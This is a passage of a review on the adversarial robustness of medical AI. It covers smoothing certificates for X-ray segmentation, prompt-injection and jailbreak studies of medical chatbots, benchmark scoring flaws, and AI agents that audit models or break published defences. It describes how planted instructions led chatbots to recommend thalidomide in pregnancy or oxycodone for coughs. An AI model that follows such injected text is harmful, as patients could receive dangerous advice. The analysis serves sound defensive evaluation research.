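Papers on smoothing usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255. If all 262,144 pixels change by one grey level, the Euclidean size of the change is √262,144 × 1/255 = 512/255, or about 2.0. A radius of 0.67 therefore covers a uniform change of only a third of a grey level.

The real figure may be half that. Diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues halve their radii to correct for this. Laousy and colleagues do not state which scale they used, but their companion paper reports that step-by-step denoising takes 258 steps at σ = 1. With the standard noise schedule, 258 steps is correct if σ is measured on the −1 to 1 scale, whereas the 0 to 1 scale would require about 400. If the medical study used the same scale, its largest radius covers about a sixth of a grey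 level. This is an inference from the number of steps, and neither paper confirms it.

The certificate also covers changes that an attacker concentrates in fewer pixels. On the 0 to 1 scale, a radius of 0.67 covers a change of three grey levels to the 3,000 pixels of one clavicle, or of one grey level to any 29,000 pixels (11% of the film). The second case is more realistic than an even change of a third of a grey level, which ordinary 8-bit image files cannot store.

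Covering every alteration of up to one grey level per pixel would require a radius of 2.0. With the same threshold, σ would have to be about 3, three times the difference between black and white. The tester could instead keep σ at 1 and raise the threshold to 0.978. After Bonferroni's correction, certifying a pixel would then require about 860 copies that all agree. Few pixels near the edge of a clavicle are likely to be that stable.

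### The gap between certificates and attacks

Ma and colleagues defeated undefended medical classifiers almost completely with changes of one grey level per pixel. For segmentation, Dong and colleagues cut an undefended network's lung score by up to three quarters with changes of eight grey levels. On a film of 512 by 512 pixels, an eight-level change can have a Euclidean size of 16, which is 24 times the largest certified radius.

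The certified radius is small but has some value. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues note that undefended classifiers of everyday photographs often drop to almost 0% accuracy under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

These attack results are for other models, however. Laousy and colleagues do not report attacking their smoothed model, so nobody knows how it behaves under changes of size between 0.67 and 16. It might fail just outside the certified radius or withstand much larger changes.

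Certificates from smoothing tend to be too pessimistic. The proof allows for the worst classifier that could have produced the votes, and a real network may be more stable. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certified radius that also uses a limit on how quickly the model's output can change. The shared threshold also loses information, because a pixel with 100 votes gets the same radius as one with 97. Even without a shared threshold, 100 unanimous votes would support a radius of only 0.93σ after a Bonferroni correction.

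Attacks, by contrast, can overestimate robustness because they can miss harmful alterations. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), an attack designed for segmentation was substantially stronger than attacks adapted from classification. Dong and colleagues used PGD, which comes from classification, so their lowest score may still be too high.

A tester could narrow the gap by attacking the smoothed model and measuring the attack's size by Euclidean distance, as the certificate does. The attack would have to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, as adaptive attacks on other randomised defences do. If it broke the clavicle outline at a size of 1, the tester would know that the true limit lies between 0.67 and 1.

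### Medical certificates from 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have followed up on this work in medicine. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis et al., 2026) discusses only two earlier medical studies in its review of certified robustness. Some of the newer guarantees are also weaker than a worst-case certificate.

Hashemi and colleagues tested a lung segmentation network on 512 by 512 pixel X-rays and another network on retinal images. Their method draws 8,000 random alterations from a chosen set and records the network's outputs. From these it calculates a range for each pixel that should contain its scores under the next random alteration. A pixel counts as robust if it keeps its original label throughout the range. The calculation took 5.6 minutes on average for the lung network.

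The guarantee holds with probability 0.999 for a randomly drawn alteration, with 0.997 confidence in that figure. This is useful for random faults but not for attacks, since an attacker can search for the one alteration in a thousand that falls outside the range.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a medical vision-language model. It adds noise only to the scan, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the question.

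CalCErt deals with a model's confidence instead of its answers. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Fillioux and colleagues group images by confidence and try to limit how far an attack of Euclidean size 0.1 can push confidence and accuracy apart. Their limit for each group adds up three terms:

limit = gap on unaltered images + allowance for sampling error + L × 0.1

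L is the steepest slope of the model's confidence around any image in the group. In an invented example, a group of 200 images has a gap of 0.04 and a slope of 0.5. The sampling allowance is about 0.10, so the limit is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.19.

The weak point is L, which Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. They measure the slope only at the unaltered image, and it may be steeper a short distance away. In tests on 11 kinds of medical image, the limit held for 90% to 99% of groups when the test images resembled the earlier ones. On three sets of organ images that differed from the earlier ones, it held for as few as 23% of groups with one network. These tests used noise and standard attacks, so stronger attacks might break the limit more often. The limit is a useful estimate, but a hospital should not treat it as proof.

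### Plausible changes outside the radius

Many ordinary changes to a medical image are far larger than any of these radii. Brightening a 512 by 512 film by ten grey levels is a change with a Euclidean size of 20, about 30 times the largest radius that Laousy and colleagues certified. A radiologist would read the brighter film the same way, but the certificate does not cover it.

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested how random image changes affect an ordinary ResNet-18, without smoothing, on images of bowel tissue. The model classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.8% under brightness changes in one direction and 76.8% in the other, and to 40.2% under motion blur. No attacker chose these changes, so accuracy in the worst case within the same limits cannot be higher.

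An attacker who cannot succeed within the certified radius can make a larger change that still looks natural, as in the films altered with an image generator. This is one reason to agree with the title of *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025).

Smoothing can cover some natural changes if the tester replaces pixel noise with another kind of random change. Fischer and colleagues rotated three-dimensional shapes by random angles and certified the labels of the shapes' parts against rotations of up to about 10 degrees. Accuracy fell from 77% to 61%. A similar method could certify an X-ray model against changes in brightness or a slight tilt of the patient, but each certificate would cover only the kind of change the tester had chosen.

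## Medical chatbots given malicious instructions

A robustness certificate covers every alteration within a given distance of the original input. That distance is easy to calculate for a scan, but researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for the text people type into a chatbot, so they mostly test medical chatbots by looking for failures and counting them.

### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

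Many of these tests use prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads. A chatbot receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it looks up as one stream of text. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues note in *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If a patient's letter contains an instruction to leave out a diagnosis, the model may leave it out.

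A direct prompt injection places malicious instructions in the user's own message. An indirect one places them in material that the model retrieves, such as an altered guideline, and the user may not know about them. The instructions can also be embedded in a scan, as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* treats jailbreaking as a related but distinct attack, in which users try to get past a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a request as fiction.

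### Why text has no perturbation budget

Counting changed words does not work as a way to limit an attacker. Adding "not" before "pregnant" may reverse the correct advice, while a patient can reword a whole question without changing the correct advice. There are also far too many possible alterations to check. If an attacker may add 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible additions.

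A chatbot's answers are harder to score than a classifier's labels, which are either right or wrong. A question about nausea has thousands of acceptable answers, so someone has to judge each reply. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next.

Threat models for chatbots tend to state which text the attacker controls rather than how far it may differ from the original. In *MPIB*, a medical prompt-injection benchmark (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), the attacker can write part of the user's message or a retrieved document, but not the developer's instructions. This defines the attacker's access but still permits a practically endless set of inputs, so a measured success rate describes only the messages tested.

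### Twelve scenarios and 216 conversations

The best-known medical test comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in *JAMA Network Open*. The team, which includes researchers from Asan Medical Center and Inha University in South Korea, wrote 12 scenarios in which an attacker wants a chatbot to recommend something unsuitable. Five scenarios promote red ginseng, for example to a patient with rectal bleeding. Four promote the opioid oxycodone for coughs, headache or toothache. Of the other three, one involves a dangerous drug interaction and two recommend thalidomide or methotrexate, which cause birth defects, during pregnancy.

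Each conversation had six turns. The patient asked for treatment on turn 3, received the main recommendation on turn 4, asked about safety on turn 5 and got follow-up advice on turn 6. The attack altered the patient's message on turn 3, either by linking the product to the patient's details or by adding fabricated research and guidelines.

The team ran every scenario three times on each of three models, with and without the attack, for a total of 216 conversations. All three were small, cheap models from 2024 and early 2025.

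| Model | Unsafe recommendation on turn 4 | Still present on turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an attack, the models made the unsafe recommendation on turn 4 in only 4 of 108 conversations, so the injection caused most of the failures. The evidence on persistence is weaker for opioids, because oxycodone was still in the advice on turn 6 in 18 of 36 attacked conversations but also in 10 of 36 conversations without an attack.

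The 108 attacks also cover only 36 pairs of model and scenario, each run three times, so the sample is smaller than it seems. All six unsuccessful attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three runs. The ginseng attacks succeeded in 45 of 45 conversations, and without them the overall success rate is 57 of 63, or 90%. Attacks appear to have succeeded in 42 of 45 conversations for the five scenarios that clinicians rated most dangerous. The article's text gives that count for the second-highest harm level, but its list of scenarios fits only if the labels for the two levels are swapped.

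In October 2025 the same team tested three flagship models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They ran the attack five times on each model, using only the thalidomide scenario, and altered the patient's first message with the kind of code a malicious browser extension could run. The attack succeeded all five times on GPT-5 and Gemini, and four times on Claude. No model recommended thalidomide in any of its five control runs.

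Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the attack works. The 95% confidence interval is 48% to 100% for five successes out of five and 28% to 99% for four, so the test does not show that Claude was any safer. But one success is enough to prove that a harmful input exists, and the attack succeeded at least once against every model. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The threat model is the weaker part of the study. Code that can rewrite a patient's message in the browser can usually also rewrite the chatbot's answer on the screen, which would do the same harm without attacking the model. The attack makes more sense for someone who can only plant text in a document that the chatbot will read, but the study did not test this.

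### Fixed test sets

Twelve scenarios cover very little of medicine. The obvious remedy is to test with many more prompts, and *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 18,000.

The researchers started with eight principles, such as patient privacy and avoiding misinformation, and four levels of harm, from harmless to severe. Four language models each wrote 50 prompts for every combination of principle and level, 6,400 in all. After removing near-duplicates, they had language models rewrite each of the remaining 5,340 prompts in three ways that disguise its purpose: as an indirect question, with code words, and as role-play. Another model then sorted each tested chatbot's replies into acceptances, cautious answers and refusals.

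The Safety Score is the average credit per prompt. On a harmless prompt, only an acceptance earns credit. On a harmful one, a refusal earns full credit, an acceptance earns nothing, and a cautious answer earns 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on the level of harm. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the 26 models, at 0.71, and the two lowest scored 0.53.

If the four levels are equally common, a program that refuses every request gets 0.75 on this score, higher than all 26 models. The published accuracy and F1 figures are consistent with each other only if every model correctly accepted almost no harmless prompts (F1 ignores these correct acceptances). Either the test contained hardly any harmless prompts or the models hardly ever answered them plainly. In both cases, the ranking mostly reflects how often a model holds back and is weak evidence of whether it can tell dangerous requests from harmless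 ones.

Chen and colleagues did not adapt their prompts to the models' replies, which is a larger problem for a worst-case test. A real user whose request fails can reword it and try again, but they leave attacks over several turns to future work. They also trained a classifier to recognise the three disguises and warn the chatbot, which raised the scores of weaker models considerably. But they trained it on half the prompts and tested it on the other half, so the test included no new kinds of disguise. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success near zero.

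*MPIB* is also a fixed set. Only 1,226 of its 9,697 items contain a full attack. It measures separately how often attacks cause at least moderate harm and how often they cause serious harm. A larger share of failures were only moderately harmful when the malicious text was in a retrieved document than when it was in the user's message. A defence can therefore lower the overall attack success rate without lowering the rate of serious harm by as much.

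The benchmark's absolute rates should be read with caution, however. A language model graded the replies, and 27% of its 8,515 verdicts on attacks were unreadable. The main results count those as unsafe, which is a cautious choice for a safety test, but some of the reported harm may only reflect bad formatting by the grader.

### Tests that respond to the model

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that changes as it runs. Its robustness test covered 16 models released between August 2024 and mid-2025, using questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median score was 86% on unaltered questions, and telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered it to 80%.

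They then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. An attacking program, itself built on a language model, had up to five rounds to produce a wrong answer. After each round it looked at the reply and chose from six kinds of alteration:

- replacing the correct option with "none of the options are correct" or similar
- adding sentences that hint at a wrong answer, such as a colleague's preference
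- adding irrelevant detail, such as a relative's unrelated diagnosis
- expanding the list of options to eight or nine
- changing a measurement to an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48 °C, and adding an option that reports the error
- inverting the question, so that "best medication" becomes "not the best"

Within five rounds, the median model failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

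This is strong evidence that a high exam score does not guarantee reliable answers to altered questions. It is weaker evidence of adversarial examples in the usual sense, because three of the six alterations deliberately change the correct answer. Inversion was the most effective, with an average failure rate of 60%, but it requires a model to select every option that is not the best, and a partly correct list counts as wrong. A model that independently judges each of four options correctly 90% of the time would get the full list right only 66% of the time.

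The search can also select faulty questions. Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions and judged 96% of the inversions valid but only 86% of the expanded lists. Since the attack stops as soon as a model's answer differs from the answer key, questions with a wrong key are likely to be over-represented among the failures.

Another of the study's tests fits the definition of an adversarial example better. It used 415 clinical questions and left the patient's illness unchanged. Adding one sentence to the clinical note, such as a senior doctor's opinion, changed the recommendation in 81% of cases on average. Changing the patient's social background, style of language or emotional tone did so in about 24% of cases each. Some of the changed recommendations may still be reasonable, since a senior doctor's opinion is a kind of evidence and many of these questions have no agreed answer.

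Pan and colleagues also tested models on 192 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a set written by physicians. Each reply had to meet certain criteria, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. The attack rewrote the question once to make the model miss a criterion it had met before, and the six best models missed it 76% of the time on average. The model with the highest initial score, o3, was no more robust than the other five.

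### What an average hides

All these results are rates or averages. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 690 clinical scenarios, many with misleading or missing details, and scored each reply from 0 to 1. They propose judging clinical risk primarily by the lowest score and the variance rather than the average, because one missed emergency can outweigh many good answers.

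| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.068 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.091 | 0.53 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has nearly the same average as GPT-5, but at least one of its replies failed completely, scoring zero. With 690 scenarios, a single zero lowers the average by about 0.0014, which is too little to notice. The standard deviation does not reveal the failure either, because GPT-4o has almost the same standard deviation as Claude Opus 4.1 but a lowest score of 0.47.

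The lowest score adds information but is a poor main indicator, because it can favor models that do poorly on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model with the second-lowest average of the 11 models, ties with GPT-5 on lowest score and scores well above Claude Opus 4.1.

The lowest score also depends on a single reply, so one grading mistake can determine it. GPT-5 first graded the replies, including its own, and people then checked about 10% of them, including all the high-risk cases. Most corrections were in dangerous situations such as chest pain, where GPT-5 had given too much credit to sympathetic replies that left out an urgent step.

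People also miss failures. When Hauke and colleagues used hidden instructions to make an older open model leave findings out of its answers, two physicians who read the answers flagged almost none of them. An answer like that could get full marks, in which case the minimum score would not reflect the failure.

### The worst of how many answers?

A chatbot's minimum score can only fall or stay the same as a tester collects more answers. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply 0.5% of the time, a tester has a 26% chance of seeing one after 60 questions and a 97% chance after 690. A tester who asks only 60 questions will therefore probably report a much better minimum for the same chatbot than one who asks 690.

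Even without an attacker, a medical chatbot's answers to the same question can vary widely in quality. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a measure called "worst at k", the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question. On 60 cases with 10 answers each, the score of the steadiest model, MedGPT, fell by about a third as k rose to 10, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds. Using the same k for every model makes the comparison fair, because the lowest score tends to fall as more answers are sampled.

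Attack success rates also depend on how many rounds the test allows. If each round of the test by Pan and colleagues had an independent 43% chance of success, five rounds would produce the 94% they reported. The rounds were not independent, because the attack adapted to earlier replies, but a limit of one round or fifty would have given a different success rate.

The newest medical figures show how much the number of attempts matters. *TAF-MED* (August 2026) tested each model in 50 conversations with users who say they intend to treat themselves. The figures below use physicians' judgements.

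| Model | First reply unsafe | Any reply unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32% | 82% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 100% |

A test that stopped after one reply would have rated GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models equally safe. Over the whole conversation, the rates range from 50% to 70%, although with 50 conversations each figure has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. These models are more recent than any in the studies above, but their developers have since released newer ones.

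For a hospital, the share of replies below a stated safety threshold is more useful than the lowest score, provided that the report also gives the number of attempts. For example, if none of 690 replies is dangerous, the true rate for similar questions could still be about 0.4%, or 400 in 100,000. This estimate applies only to ordinary users, because an attacker does not pick questions at random and may need only one that works.

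### Would anyone really type that?

Another objection to these tests is that the altered questions are nothing like those a chatbot would be asked in a clinic. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies published up to September 2025. They counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician might ask such a question in routine work. Eleven studies passed, 3 were mixed and 19 failed, 15 of them because they involved deliberate deception. Others replaced medical terms with blank markers or swapped the patient's sex without clinical reason.

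The studies that failed the criterion include an early version of the work by Pan and colleagues, what appears to be an early version of the *JAMA Network Open* study, and *CARES*. These failures are less serious than they sound, because the criterion excludes attackers almost by definition. A fraudster might plant false guidelines in a patient's message, though a clinician never would. Chang and colleagues accept that stress tests measure something different from tests of routine use, and they recommend doing both.

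Their criticism is more convincing for studies that use attacks to draw conclusions about everyday reliability. Pan and colleagues do this when they present their failure rates as evidence about "real-world healthcare reliability". Some of their alterations could easily occur without an attacker. A nurse may mistype a temperature, and a referral letter may mention what a senior colleague thinks. But hardly any clinician would ask for a list of every treatment that is not the best one.

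The review gives each study a single verdict, so it cannot separate these cases. It rates an experiment on how authority affects chatbots, which some of the reviewers ran themselves, as plausible, but rates the whole of Pan and colleagues' early version as implausible, although their published study uses similar cues. Judging each alteration separately and reporting a failure rate for each would be more informative. Xian and colleagues similarly recommend specifying in advance which problems a test should cover. Pan and colleagues already report their exam results by alteration, so a hospital worried about accidents could ignore the inverted questions and look at the mistyped measurements.

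## Proposed evaluation protocols and regulators' requirements

The argument over which chatbot questions are plausible is part of a wider disagreement about what a robustness evaluation should contain. Researchers have proposed four main approaches, and a good result means something different under each.

| Approach | What the tester does | What a good result means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
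| Attack checklist | States a threat model, attacks the model in several ways and checks that the attacks work | These attacks found few failures within the stated limits | Stronger attacks, and changes outside the limits |
| Specification | Lists the problems a model is likely to meet in one task and tests each | The model copes with the listed problems | Rare failures and attacks that nobody listed |
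| Weighted score | Runs a fixed set of tests and averages the results | The average is high | Complete failure on one of the tests |
| Automated testing | Gives software or an AI agent the model to attack | The software found few failures | Attacks that the software cannot invent |

### Checklists for attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers who claim that a defence works to state the threat model and design an adaptive attack against the defence. It also recommends trying other kinds of attack, including one that uses no gradients and one prepared on a similar model. Researchers should report every attack setting and the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and publish the code and trained model so that others can try to break the defence.

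The guide's sanity checks, such as whether a larger attack budget does more damage, require the least effort. Readers can apply several of them to a published table in a few minutes, as with the chest X-ray studies whose attacks turned out to be weak.

A mediocre attack can still pass every check, because the checks detect only broken attacks. Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy to 80%, 70% and 55% at perturbation budgets of one, two and four grey levels, and to 0% with no limit. These results would pass, even though a better attack might lower accuracy to 20% at one grey level. Only a stronger attack can reveal this weakness, and the main reason to publish the model is so that others can try one.

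Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of hospital systems to test with a range of substitute models that differ from the target in architecture, training data and pre-training, which fits the checklist. However, they also advise developers not to rely only on standard components or disclose design details, which contradicts the guide.

Both recommendations make sense for their intended readers. A researcher who withholds a model prevents others from checking the claim, while a manufacturer who publishes one gives attackers an exact copy on which to develop attacks. A manufacturer could give the model to independent testers in confidence and publish the threat model and results. It should report white-box and transfer results separately so that a hospital can see how much of the protection depends on secrecy. If the white-box figure is 0% and the transfer figure is 80%, a single leak could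 eliminate all 80 points of protection.

Ghamizi and colleagues add requirements specific to medicine: several datasets and architectures, and metrics suited to X-rays that show more than one disease. These requirements quickly multiply the number of runs, and three datasets, two architectures, four attacks and four budgets already require 96. Their own experiment covered several datasets and architectures but used a weak attack, so a tester with limited time should probably get one attack working properly before adding datasets.

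None of these checklists sets a minimum score for robustness, so a report can meet every recommendation even if the model's robust accuracy is 5%.

### Listing the likely failures first

Xian and colleagues would rather start with the problems a model is likely to meet. They examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, large models adaptable to many medical tasks, and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets. They consider this a convenient but weak substitute, because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from external sites, which would be five models if the sample was 51, a size that fits the percentages.

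Their remedy is a robustness specification, a list of priorities that the tester draws up in advance for one task. For each item, the tester needs to know what degrades the input and which measure of performance has to hold up. One example is for a chatbot that advises on over-the-counter medicines and can prepare a request for them. It covers:

- conversations of up to 12 turns about primary care medicines
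- patients who leave out part of their information
- specialised vocabulary, including the products of major drug companies
- drug combinations, recommended amounts and dosage limits
- harmful interactions and the patient's history
- stock and provider preferences
- requests for prescription drugs, which the chatbot should refuse
- typing errors and reworded questions
- off-topic requests and drugs that do not exist

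The items set priorities among possible tests. For text, Xian and colleagues would test misleading medical details before random letter changes. For scans, they would test variations in the shape and position of organs. A test of uncertainty might show a model a chest X-ray and ask about a knee injury, to see if it detects that the necessary information is missing.

Someone still has to decide how to measure each item, and that decision matters as much as the item itself. In a hypothetical test, a tester writes 20 versions of each of 200 questions, and 99% of the chatbot's answers are safe. If the errors are independent, only about 82% of the questions get a safe answer to all 20 versions. A hospital that reads the average would expect one unsafe answer in 100, but a patient who tried all 20 versions of a question would have nearly a one-in-five chance of getting at least one. Xian and colleagues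 allow for this by including the worst-case instance in their list of robustness concepts, but their example doesn't specify which of the two figures to report.

Xian and colleagues argue that, for efficiency, it is enough to protect performance under commonly anticipated problems. The main objection is that the likely failures are not the worst ones. Their approach is reasonable for accidents but poorly suited to fraud, because a fraudster looks for inputs that nobody anticipated. The chatbot's list omits malicious instructions planted in a patient's message, although such instructions usually succeeded in the *JAMA Network Open* study.

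They describe the two approaches as overlapping, so the obvious fix is to add an attacker to the list. The new item might read "an attacker controls one document that the chatbot retrieves and has 50 attempts". The tester would then need an adaptive attack for that item, and everything in the 2019 guide would apply to that attack.

A manufacturer who writes the specification can also leave out whatever the model does badly. Xian and colleagues want the wider research community to endorse specifications, which would help. They also want specifications to inform numerical limits on risk, but their two examples contain none. Both state only that the model "has been extensively tested" under the listed conditions.

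### One score for everything

Checklists and specifications produce long reports, and a hospital choosing between products may want a single number. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, uses one called the Security Posture Score, which comes from a companion paper by the same author:

score = 100 × (0.35 × FGSM + 0.25 × membership + 0.20 × calibration + 0.20 × boundary)

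Each component runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

- FGSM is 1 minus the fall in AUC under a single-step attack.
- Membership measures how poorly an attacker can tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. It is 1 if the attacker does no better than guessing.
- Calibration falls from 1 to 0 as the average gap between predicted and actual risk grows from zero to about 8 percentage points.
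- Boundary starts from correctly classified patients and moves each one in small steps towards the nearest patient of the opposite class. It is the average number of steps before the prediction changes, divided by the maximum of 100.

A model that scores 80 or more is rated "production", one that scores from 65 to 80 is "conditional", and one that scores lower is "not recommended". The reference scores cover six models. Three classify breast tumours from 30 measurements of cell samples, using a public dataset from Wisconsin with 569 cases. The other three predict death in intensive care from eight values such as heart rate and age.

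| Task and model | FGSM | Membership | Calibration | Boundary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.84 |
| Breast, random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.21 |
| Breast, XGBoost with adversarial training | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.41 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.60 |
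| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.60 |
| Intensive care, XGBoost with adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.71 |

A weighted average can hide one very weak component behind strong ones. Suppose a model scores 0 on the boundary test, because the slightest perturbation of the input changes its prediction, and 1 on everything else. Its total is still 80, which is enough for a verdict of "production".

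The FGSM component penalizes failure even less. Eniolade writes that a model whose AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance, scores near 0 on this component, but the formula gives 0.5. If the other components are perfect, the total is 82.5, so a model reduced to chance by the simplest attack in the field can still earn the top verdict.

The formula also gives no points for a correct diagnosis. A program that assigns every patient the same risk, equal to the group average, would score 100. No attack can lower its AUC, it reveals nothing about who was in the training data, its predicted risk matches the actual rate, and its prediction never changes during the boundary walk.

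Only the FGSM and boundary components, which carry 55% of the weight, concern altered inputs, and both have technical problems. On the breast data, FGSM may change every measurement by up to 0.15 in its own units. That is trivial for the area of a cell nucleus, which is in the hundreds, but it exceeds the whole range of the smoothness measurement. The boundary walk has steps of 0.05, so 100 steps cover only five units. If those are also the measurements' original units, the short distance would explain why all three breast models score at least 0.974.

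For the four tree models, the test computes the FGSM attack on a logistic regression and transfers it to them. Eniolade acknowledges that the two perfect FGSM scores may mean either that adversarial training worked or that the logistic regression was too different from the target for the attack to find harmful directions. A search that uses the model's outputs, or an exact check of the trees, could show which explanation is correct.

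The simplest improvement would be to set a minimum for each component and report all four. With an illustrative minimum of 0.5, the breast XGBoost model would pass and the intensive-care model would fail on calibration and boundary. A hospital could then see which components a model had failed, although the attacks would be no stronger.

### Audits by software and by AI agents

Eniolade's main experiment tested whether AI agents could carry out this audit. Each agent received a model to audit, patient data and written instructions with pseudocode (a plain-language outline of the program) for all four tests. It had to write the working code, run it and submit the scores within 40 commands. Three AI models served as agents, and each attempted all six audits three times.

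Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 attempts, and the older GPT-4o succeeded in 11. In one failure, GPT-4o computed acceptable values for all four components but combined them wrongly, reporting 34.84 instead of 56.84. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed about 25 minutes for all six audits, and its 18 attempts cost about $12 in total. Much stronger models have come out since, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip carrying out a written audit.

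But the agents followed instructions, and a weak protocol gives a weak result even when followed faithfully. To succeed, an agent had to come within 5 points of the reference score and within 0.10 on each component, so it could not get credit for finding a better attack. If an agent had replaced FGSM with a stronger method and cut a component from 1.0 to 0.3, the scoring would have marked that component as an error.

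*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a software package with more than 50 attacks. The package first runs quick checks for gradient masking, then attacks the model under several kinds of limit on changes to the input and reports the worst result. On ten models from a public ranking for small everyday photographs, worst-case accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than accuracy under the usual per-pixel limit. Accuracy averaged over all kinds of limit was 12.3 points lower than under the per-pixel limit. The abstract mistakenly gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, which is 11.2. The results are useful evidence against reporting accuracy under only one kind of limit, although none of the models was medical.

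The check for gradient masking is less convincing. Its main warning sign is an average gradient size above 0.1. A model that rounds its output to yes or no has a gradient of zero and would not trigger it. Talluri adds two more signs and flags a model when at least two of the three appear, but the rounded model would probably trigger only one, the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks. Talluri reports catching 92% of 12 known cases, so the result must depend heavily on the kind of masking. In the main test, the two flagged models were the two least robust of the ten.

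The package also has a summary score, weighted 40% on ordinary accuracy, 40% on the attacks' average failure rate and 20% on certificates. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, has no certificates and faces ten attacks, nine that never work and one that always does. It scores 0.74, only 0.04 less than the 0.78 it would score if all ten attacks had failed.

Talluri calls the choice of attacks "adaptive" because the software records which ones worked before. That does not make the attacks adaptive in the 2019 guide's sense. Tramèr and colleagues thought that adaptive attacks in that sense could not be automated.

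*AutoAdvExBench*, a preprint by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), measures how well AI agents can break defences. An agent receives the paper describing a defence and the code implementing it, and has to produce images that defeat it. The tester only needs to run the defended model on those images to see whether the attack worked. The team found 211 sufficiently different papers with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. These 46 papers gave 51 defences, and the team added 24 from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

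In the final version, from July 2025, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%) but 13% and 30% of the real defences.

These appear to be the newest scores on the benchmark, and they probably understate what agents can do now. The best agent in the March 2025 preprint had broken only 21% of the real defences. Work on language models also suggests that agents have improved. Agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier ones, and *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an automated attacker that learns by playing against an improving defender. Neither result concerns clinical classifiers.

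An AI agent's failure to break a defence is hard to interpret. Suppose that a skilled person could break 90 of 100 published defences, and that an agent breaks 37 of those 90. Of the 63 defences the agent does not break, 53 (84%) are still breakable. If a better agent breaks 80, half of the remaining 20 are still breakable. A manufacturer that reports "an AI agent could not break our model" should therefore also report how often the same agent breaks defences that are known to be weak.

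In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, partly because of careless evaluation. They expect these difficulties to be worse for large language models, where the problems are also less clearly defined.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

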